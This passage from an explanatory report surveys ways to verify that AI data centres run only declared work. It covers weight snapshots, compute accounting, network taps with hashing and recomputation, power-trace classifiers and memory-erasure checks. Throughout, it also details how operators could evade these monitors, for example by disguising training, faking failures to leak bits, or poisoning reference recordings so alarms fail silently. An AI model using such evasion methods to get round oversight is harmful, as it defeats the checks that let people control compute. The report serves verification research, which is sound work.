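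One approach is to compare the number of chips that manufacturers have sold with the number in known buildings. Few companies make advanced chips or the high-bandwidth memory they need, so supply can be estimated even for a secretive producer. For example, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its chips would still provide only about 11 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA's output that year.

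The comparison is too coarse to reveal a single site. More than half of the world's AI computing capacity is probably missing from Epoch AI's database, and most of that missing capacity is presumably in ordinary data centres too small or too old to be listed. Under the assumptions used above, 4,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA made over a million chips for China in nine months, and 4,000 is 0.4 percent of a million.

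An operator hiding 4,000 AI chips would need only 5.6 MW of IT power for them. A government could search utility records for unexplained demand and inspect likely buildings with satellites and thermal cameras, but the operator could put the chips in a factory that already used that much electricity. Hiding 100,000 chips would be much harder because they would need about 140 MW and matching cooling and power equipment.

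Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people and apply to hidden sites as well as known ones:

- **Whistleblower programmes** would protect and reward staff who report a violation. They need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.
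- **Interviews** with engineers and managers could expose inconsistent stories, unless the staff lie well.
- **Intelligence agencies** could intercept communications or recruit informants, and a state could start this without the other side's consent. Other countries would find it hard to check the results.

A large secret project needs builders, electricians, chip buyers and engineers, and any of them might reveal it. No state has yet tested these methods against a hidden AI data centre, and Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear.

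### Capacity is not a list of jobs

Even after observers find a site and estimate its size, they may not know who uses it. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under arrangements that are often secret, and that a single data centre can run many jobs for different customers.

Suppose New Carlisle's 1,037 MW powered H100s at 1.4 kW each. The site would have about 740,000 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation could together complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two days. One percent of them could do it in about 200 days, using roughly 10 MW. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for the site is several hundred megawatts, so the run would be invisible from outside. Even with an exact reading of the site's total power, an inspector could not distinguish the run from serving customers without the operator's job records and measurements from inside the building.

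## How can an inspector check that a data centre runs only the work it declares?

An inspector cannot tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones by looking at a data centre's thousands of identical chips, because both kinds of run use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check, and later designs have built on it. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

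### Saving snapshots of the weights

During training, a model's current weights are split across the high-bandwidth memory of many chips. In Shavit's plan, each chip's built-in software (firmware) copies its share at random moments, some days apart, and calculates a short code, or hash, from it. The operator stores the copy, and the inspector can later collect the hash. If the operator could predict these moments, it could load fake weights just before each one.

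An inspector cannot tell from a snapshot of the weights alone what training produced them. The operator therefore keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. To explain a snapshot, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to exactly the weights in it. Shavit thinks it plausible, but has not proved, that a false transcript leading to the same weights would be very hard to find.

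Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that an operator could not leave any out of its count. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, read their serial numbers and hashes, and look for signs of tampering. These visits matter because anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections.

The number of visits depends on how likely one random chip is to reveal the forbidden run:

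q = share of the operator's chips in the run × chance that such a chip saved a snapshot

To have a probability p of finding at least one such chip, the inspector needs to visit

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) chips

Training Chinchilla in 30 days would take 222 H100s running at their peak rate. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, that is 0.22 percent of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips in the run would save at least one during it, so the share of all chips holding a snapshot from the run, q, is about 0.21 percent. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, the inspector has to visit about 1,090 chips a month, or 13,300 a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies more chips, so about 770 visits a year would be enough.

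The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the permitted amount of computation. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped the run there.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to make 232,000 chip checks a year, which would take about 232 inspectors if each made 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

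The plan has two large gaps. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish these from training. Shavit would exempt some chips until somebody solves this problem, so the inspector could vouch only for the others.

### Balancing the chip-hours

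Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into two tasks. One is to show that the declared work is accurate and follows the rules. The other is to show that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Hidden sites call for the searches of power records, buildings and chip sales described above. For known sites, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the inspector tries to balance the books:

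chips × hours = chip-hours of declared jobs + chip-hours of proven idle time

They prefer to count computation because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up very little space.

In the earlier example of a site with 1,000 chips, the left side is 720,000 chip-hours for the month and the right side is 600,000 + 90,000, which leaves 30,000 unexplained. This balance is reliable only if its entries are accurate, and the operator supplied most of them. The inspector can confirm the number of chips from serial numbers. The inspector could get evidence that chips are idle by measuring their electric current, or by filling their memory so that nothing else fits. To check the declared jobs, the inspector can recompute a sample of them.

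Recomputation shows that a job is real but not how long it took. Suppose a training run needed 500,000 chip-hours at 45 percent utilisation. If the operator declares 600,000 chip-hours, utilisation appears to be an unremarkable 37.5 percent, and the operator can use the extra 100,000 chip-hours for undeclared work. The inspector therefore needs to know how fast the job should have run on those machines, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an unsolved research problem. An operator might also run a job once and enter it twice, and a recomputed result would match both entries.

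A dishonest operator will exploit whichever check the inspector does worst. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it, so even perfect recomputation achieves little if nobody has confirmed the number of chips.

### Following one request through a monitored data centre

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes how an inspector could check individual jobs without seeing the operator's secrets. Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The design is for rival states that do not trust each other's chips, and it can be added to existing data centres.

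Guards and sensors first make sure that a group of perhaps a few hundred chips can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. On each cable sits a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic. A customer's request to a language model then goes through the following steps:

1. The request enters through the cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and commands from staff.
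2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets. It does not interpret them, so it cannot tell which ones belong to the request.
3. The hashes travel to the inspector along an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, sends the same light to the operator. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job.
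5. Days or months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random.
6. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre, along with the model's weights and the details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. At least three sets of computers do the check separately. The operator trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, runs the model again and compares the answers.
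8. The computers then test whether the job followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
9. If all three agree, a short result leaves the sealed area, again through a splitter so that both sides see it. If there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that the inspector chose.

Running a large model requires a fast, complicated chip that the inspector may not trust. In step 7, a small, simple processor therefore gives the fast chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. The small processor then compares the chip's output with the claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot fake a match because it never received that answer.

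If the operator cannot supply traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the recomputed answer differs, the operator may have lied about the job or recorded a setting wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result is released and both sides investigate.

### Why a hash binds the operator without revealing secrets

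A common hash function, SHA-256, turns any amount of data into a 256-bit hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Once the inspector has the hash, the operator cannot replace the traffic with something more innocent, just as a provider using CoIn cannot alter its record of hidden reasoning. The inspector also cannot work backwards from the hash to the traffic.

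However, the inspector can guess what a hashed message says. Suppose an operator sends each token of an answer in a separate message, the rest of the message follows a predictable template, and the tap hashes each message. If the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are only 200,000 possible hashes. The inspector could calculate them all in advance and look up each token of the answer by its hash.

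Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate how much text each hash has to cover to prevent this. They assume that the inspector has a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which tries 200 trillion inputs per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. Ordinary text is predictable, so they allow only 1,000 likely choices for each token. Seven tokens then have

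1,000⁷ = 10²¹ combinations

and the chip would get through them in about two months. With ten tokens there are 10³⁰ combinations, which would take it about 160 million years. The researchers recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 packets.

The sealed computers put the operator's secrets at greater risk, because some belong to the inspector and all handle weights and customers' data. Even if their only output is "pass" or "fail", the inspector's machine could leak one bit by failing on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. The sealed area may need only three racks, which the operator can guard far more closely than a whole data centre.

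### How many records to check

The inspector can open only a tiny fraction of the records. If a share p of them is false and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent are false, each check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector finds at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. Cankaya gives these figures for other sample sizes:

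| Records checked | Finds at least one if 1% are false | Finds at least one if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records hardly affects how much assurance a sample gives, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day. Three thousand checks would cover one request in 5.7 million and give the same assurance as at a much smaller site.

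The calculation assumes that a check never passes a false record. If checks miss half of the false records, the inspector needs about 6,000 checks. The calculation also assumes that the operator has committed to every record before the inspector chooses which ones to check, since otherwise the operator could correct the chosen ones.

Even a small share of undeclared work can matter at a large site. Suppose the records represent equal amounts of computation and 0.1 percent of a 200,000-chip site, or 200 chips, is doing undeclared work. If those chips are H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, nearly the 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for training DeepSeek-V3. An inspector worried about a run of that size would want far more than 3,000 checks a year.

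Repeated checks raise the chance of detection. An operator with a 10 percent chance of being caught each month has a 72 percent chance of being caught within a year. Cankaya assumes that states in an agreement would cheat only if they expected to stay hidden, so inspections can deter cheating without making it impossible, provided that detection is likely enough and its consequences serious enough to outweigh the gain.

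Sampling finds false records but not missing ones. If an operator runs a hidden job and sends nothing through the tap, there is no hash for the inspector to sample. To find that job, the inspector has to notice that the declared work doesn't account for all the chip-hours.

### Getting the same answer twice

An honest recomputation can give a different result from the original because computers round numbers after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

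AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. The order affects rounding, and a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, which may change the rest of the answer. A different answer has a completely different hash, so an honest operator could fail the check.

Cankaya's solution is for the operator to record everything that affects the rounding:

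- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the software divided the model among the chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the last of these changes while the model is answering requests, and it can be recorded as a single number. The sealed computers can then add the numbers in the original order, even if they contain different chips. Cankaya has written a program that does this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not optimised it for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software that DeepSeek published in 2026 to make a large model's results independent of the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

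An inspector could instead use a statistical test that accepts small differences. This is easier for the operator, but a dishonest one could use the tolerated differences to hide information in the answers.

Training is harder to check. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would recompute only some of the segments between saved copies of the weights. If a run has 1,000 segments and 5 percent of them are false, the inspector needs to recompute 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. That takes almost 6 percent of the computing used for the original run, whereas checking 59 chatbot answers would take very little. The inspector would also need to detect code and data designed to make a false segment pass, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

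### Where to put the taps and what they cost

The cheapest place for a tap is on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a 200,000-chip site serving customers sends out only about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, the estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic. It includes 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each to calculate the hashes and 300 optical transmitters and receivers at $450:

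150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

That is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's first Colossus data centre cost, according to Epoch AI. The figure covers only materials, not development, guards or the sealed computers.

| Cables with taps | What the traffic contains | Estimated share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | Requests, answers and commands | About 0.01% |
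| To storage | Training data, weights and saved copies of models | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Intermediate results of calculations | 0.2–1.5% |

The operator also has to store the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token, would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much data would cost about €22.5 million. They regard this as an upper limit, since an operator could compress the data or rebuild the packaging from the tokens. The costs do not seem large enough to rule out the method, though no one has tested the estimates by fitting taps to a large AI data centre.

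Taps on the outside cables also have to prevent the operator from exchanging hidden signals with its own machines. The operator could hide these signals in network packet fields that can take almost any value, or in the length of the gaps between packets. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that replaces the contents of these fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. For each random number, the operator and the inspector each commit to a number, then reveal and combine the two, so neither controls the result.

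Even a perfect gateway would only stop results from leaving, not the hidden computation itself. An operator who wants a one-word answer from a secret job needs to smuggle out only a few bits. Taps inside the building would help, but the chips exchange too much data to record in full, so the inspector would have to sample it.

Much of that traffic also stays within groups of chips that a tap does not reach. Google's pods can contain over 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending data through a tap between pods. Within some racks, data travels over copper, which an optical splitter cannot tap.

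### Faults that look like cheating

Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from failures that Meta reported during the training of Llama 3, that large data centres have one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs. A dishonest operator could fake such failures and send a message by choosing where each answer breaks off. If answers are up to 8,000 tokens long, each break can carry about 13 bits, so 96 breaks a day would carry roughly a kilobit.

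Faults can also make an honest record fail its check. A cosmic ray may change a bit in memory, or the checking software may mishandle an unusual case. If this happens to one honest record in 10,000 and the inspector makes 3,000 checks a day, about nine checks will fail in a 30-day month at an honest site. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every failure as a violation, but if both sides always blame the equipment, a cheater can use the same excuse for real violations.

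The number of failures helps an inspector tell falsified records from ordinary faults. An operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would add about 90 failures a month to the usual nine, too many to attribute to chance. Falsifying 0.001 percent would add about one, which the inspector could not distinguish from chance. The comparison requires a reliable figure for the normal fault rate, so both sides would need a long trial period before the agreement took effect.

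For individual failures, Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal progressively more and end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the chips and finally partial penalties. Neither proposal specifies who makes the final decision if the two states disagree.

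### Relying on the chip itself

An inspector could avoid much of this equipment by trusting the operator's chips to report their own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved system software. That software can record the chip's jobs, and attestation gives the inspector a signed statement of which software is running.

In confidential computing, the operator and the inspector first examine a test program, then encrypt their data so that only this program on a particular chip can decrypt it. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data and signs the result. An inspector could use this to test a secret model with secret questions.

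According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Both sides wanted that pilot to work, whereas a state trying to deceive an inspector would have the chips in its own buildings for years. The inspector would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips.

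Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a separate guarantee processor, which sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, examines the data going in and out, and can block work that breaks the rules. The guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip, so both sides could vet it more easily. The strongest versions would need new hardware around the AI chip. The ability to block work also gives power to whoever controls the processor, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any blocking.

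### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust any chip. It lets the inspector check mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without learning the secret inputs. An AI operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. In most current systems, however, the inspector still learns the model's architecture.

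Proving what a model computed is difficult because the proof takes far more computation than the work itself. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Processing those tokens takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, or roughly 0.4 seconds on the same chip at 40 percent utilisation, so the proof took about 2,000 times as long.

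If the same ratio applied to training, proving every step of a one-month run would occupy the same number of chips for over 160 years. Shavit judged in 2023 that such methods could not yet handle the training of leading models, and the systems Cankaya describes in 2026 prove only inference.

An inspector can keep the computation manageable by requiring proofs for only a random sample of customers' requests. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the chips at a site with 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of all requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, but this estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models.

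Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven result may differ slightly from the one the customer received. Reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed computers once the proofs become practical.

| Method | What the inspector has to trust | Overhead | Maturity |
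|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and recomputation | Its own computers and the physical guarding of the site | Up to about 2% of the data centre's cost for taps, plus storage and the sealed computers | Parts exist, but no complete system |
| Attestation and confidential computing | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Pauses for recording, and replacement of insecure chips | On the market, with a pilot for safety tests |
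| Guarantee processors | A jointly vetted processor and its enclosure | New hardware beside each AI chip | Design stage |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | About 2,000 times the original computation in one test | Shown for inference on a 13-billion-parameter model |

### What engineers have built

The components for monitoring a data centre are more advanced than any complete system. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, which shows that taps can produce reliable records of what traders do. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial switch to remove hidden signals from network traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Both, however, depend on somebody trusting the device.

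Nuclear inspectors have had to solve a similar problem. They developed systems that measure a warhead's radiation and show only whether it passes, without revealing its design. But according to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that rival states could both trust produced only extremely simple chips. This is why the MIRI design relies on glass splitters and on each side checking the other's computers.

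The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest cables inside a data centre. The sealed computers, with rival parties checking each other's results, are also still a proposal.

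The largest untested assumption is that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables. An operator could try to send signals by radio or through the building's power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block every such signal and aims to hold them below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, sending out the weights of Large 4 would take about 266 years, but sending a 1,000-word answer would take less than a minute.

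## Can electrical measurements reveal undeclared work on a chip?

A chip draws current to run any job, including one that network taps might miss. The current varies with the calculation, and training produces a different pattern from inference. An inspector who records the current may therefore be able to tell that a chip is doing something the operator did not declare.

### Why training and inference draw different currents

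A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates the answer token by token at a speed limited by memory bandwidth, so those units are often idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts a GPU's power draw at 80 to 90 percent of its rated power during prefill and 40 to 60 percent during decode. For a chip rated at 700 W, that is 560 to 630 W during prefill and 280 to 420 W during decode. Most servers handle many requests at once, some in each phase, so their power draw varies with the mix of phases.

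Training repeats a cycle of forward and backward passes. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass appears as a short burst of high power. The backward pass, which takes about twice the computation, lasts longer. Power drops whenever the software pauses to save a copy of the weights.

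After the backward pass, the software changes the weights. This optimiser update is probably limited by how fast the chip can move data, so the current dips briefly. Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update makes training stand out more than anything else.

### Recording the current from outside

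A chip's built-in sensors already measure its power use, but the operator's software reports the readings and could fake them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Baker and colleagues therefore propose separate sensors that do not rely on the chip's own security features.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a power cable. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a small voltage in the loop. Their instrument recorded this voltage about 10 million times a second. The inspector needs no software from the operator, but must have access to the machine and prevent tampering with the coil.

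The coil does not respond to a steady current, so it records the pattern of power use but not the total. Total energy is weak evidence anyway. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, an inspector could not rule out hidden work larger than a chip's whole declared capacity. The upper limit on hidden work was much lower when the inspector could rerun the declared work.

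### Learning from examples of training

The inspector can interpret the recordings by collecting labelled examples of training, inference and other work, then training a classifier to tell them apart.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples on a single H200. The samples covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 other activities, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. For each sample they calculated 30 features, including how much of the variation occurred at each frequency. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify whether the work was AI and, if so, whether it was training.

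The classifier was right for 97 percent of samples from models it had not learned from, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training". Accuracy was still 95 percent with only one reading in 256, so a much slower instrument might be enough. However, the inference samples contained only prefill and left out the decode phase. Prefill is probably harder to tell apart from training than decode is, because it resembles the forward pass of training.

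The researchers also recorded 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. To imitate an operator with a new disguise, they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of samples for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the optimiser update raised that figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the models measured.

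Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy using the chip's own telemetry instead of an outside probe. Their classifier read nine values once a second, including power, temperature and memory in use, on nine types of GPU. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training samples. The designers of the hardest disguises knew how the classifier worked. Accuracy on these disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the classifier had not been trained on the one being tested.

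These results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware. Rahman and Tajdari also compared the GPU's telemetry with readings from a wall-socket meter on a desktop computer. During several kinds of disguised training, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work. The wall meter recorded this extra power but the GPU's telemetry did not, which is a reason to measure outside the GPU.

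A classifier can also mislabel innocent work that differs from its training examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published samples and applied them to new recordings. The one trained with examples of disguised training labelled every sample of declared prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of the prefill but completely missed one run of hidden training. Differences between the instruments may explain part of these errors.

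### Learning only the permitted work

Kimpson's main experiment tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart (2025) had described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A signature check learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so the inspector does not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson's version works as follows:

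1. The inspector records the current on the operator's chip during each kind of declared work. In the experiment, these were decode, prefill and idling.
2. A program cuts the recordings into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current.
3. An isolation forest learns from these windows. It splits them into groups at random, again and again. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
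4. The inspector scores a second set of recordings of declared work and chooses the threshold that 5 percent of their windows exceed.
5. During monitoring, the program scores the latest five seconds once every second. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

The last step keeps a single odd window from raising an alarm. On the day of the test, 0.6 percent of decode windows exceeded the threshold. If these errors were independent, the chance of finding three in a given group of five would be

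10 × 0.006³ ≈ 2 in a million

Successive windows share four of their five seconds, however, so errors tend to come together and the rule protects less than this suggests.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. The test day included 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 of those as detected although an alarm was already on when they began, and the median delay excludes them.

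The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A classifier that learned from labelled examples of training on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms. The signature check's main advantage is therefore that it needs no examples of forbidden work.

The scores for declared and hidden work overlapped slightly. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and the hidden training closest to it scored as low as 0.66.

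An alarm also shows only that the work differs from the declaration. Undeclared calculations unrelated to AI correctly kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Its score also flagged a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded every change to the weights. To find out what set off an alarm, the inspector would need job records or recomputation.

### When the reference recording is wrong

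The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings, one for learning and one for setting the threshold. A mistake in either set can ruin the check. Kimpson left out some of the declared work and got two very different failures.

| Used for learning | Used for the threshold | Hidden training | Declared idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm |
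| Decode | Decode | Flagged, but often during an existing alarm | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the monitor was never trained on readings from an idle chip, so it raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle. This makes it useless, but the inspector will soon notice the false alarms.

In the third row, the monitor was not trained on idling either, so it gives idle windows high scores. Some of these windows are in the recordings used to set the threshold, which raises it from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training then scores below the threshold and triggers no alarms. The inspector cannot tell from this that the monitor has failed, because a working monitor at an honest site would also raise no alarms.

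An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the inspector makes the reference recordings. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors make sure no training can run during the recording. They should also record on several days, because a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29 percent of the decode windows from other days.

The inspector can expose a silent failure by running a known sample of training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of such a sample, while the failed one flagged 0.17 percent of the windows.

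A monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training. When training made up about 5 percent of the threshold recordings, the monitor flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training but missed one form of hidden training entirely. The known sample therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

### False alarms at 100,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours is easy to investigate on a single chip. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same rate, the inspector would get

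100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms per hour

If hidden work is rare, nearly all of these would be false.

One alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If alarms occur independently at a steady rate, the 90 percent confidence interval is about 600 to 54,000 alarms an hour for the whole site. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm in the remaining 28 minutes, when the chip was decoding, but Kimpson calculates that this is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 busy chips. The test day included no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate for that phase is unknown.

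Large jobs occupy many chips, so an inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups. Suppose the chips are in servers of eight, and the inspector investigates only if alarms start on at least three chips in a server in the same minute. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the whole site would produce such a group about once every three and a half hours if the errors are independent. But a software update that changed the declared work could trigger alarms on every chip at once, and the rule would miss a hidden job on one or two chips.

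### Larger models and jobs on many chips

Kimpson's study did not test such groups, or any job that runs on more than one chip. Its model was about 6,000 times smaller than Mistral's Large 4. A commercial operator may serve many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include all this work. The study did not measure how much recording this would take. It also did not tune its disguises to defeat the monitor.

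Rahman and Tajdari tested jobs on up to eight GPUs, and their classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training in those tests. The classifier also used data on traffic between the chips, but those readings again came from the operator's hardware.

Training on many chips might be easier to detect from outside because the chips calculate together and pause together to exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose looking for this rhythm with one meter on a building's power supply, which would also avoid having a separate alarm for every chip. The rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so their program tracks its changing speed.

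In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With the most effective disguise, 13 percent of runs escaped detection for a whole day. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

The simulated hidden run accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak AI power, so these figures are weak evidence about a run on a small share of the chips. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the test with an external meter on real multi-chip training, but they do not yet have the hardware.

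## How can a chip's memory be shown to hold nothing else?

A hidden model needs memory for its weights, so an inspector can also look for undeclared work by checking memory. Because the operator's software could leave the model out of its reports, the inspector has the operator fill the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a server with 1,000 GB of memory that can return any part of 1,000 GB of random data has no room for a hidden model.

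Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. They developed it to clean cheap internet-connected devices, such as sensors, that might carry malicious software. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The method does not require security hardware in the device or trust in the device's software. It overwrites the memory but is not designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering traces of the old data.

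### Fill, challenge and deadline

The check works as follows:

1. The inspector sends the device random data, or a seed, which is a short random number from which the device can calculate the data.
2. The device writes the data to every memory location that the check covers, replacing whatever was there.
3. The inspector picks a location at random and asks what it contains.
4. The device has to answer before a deadline, for example within a thousandth of a second (1 ms). The inspector compares the answer with the correct value.
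5. The inspector repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, and the device fails if any answer is wrong or late.

To make room for a hidden model, the operator has to discard some of the random data. As with a random sample of job records, the operator's chance of passing r challenges after discarding a share s of the data is roughly

(1 − s)ʳ

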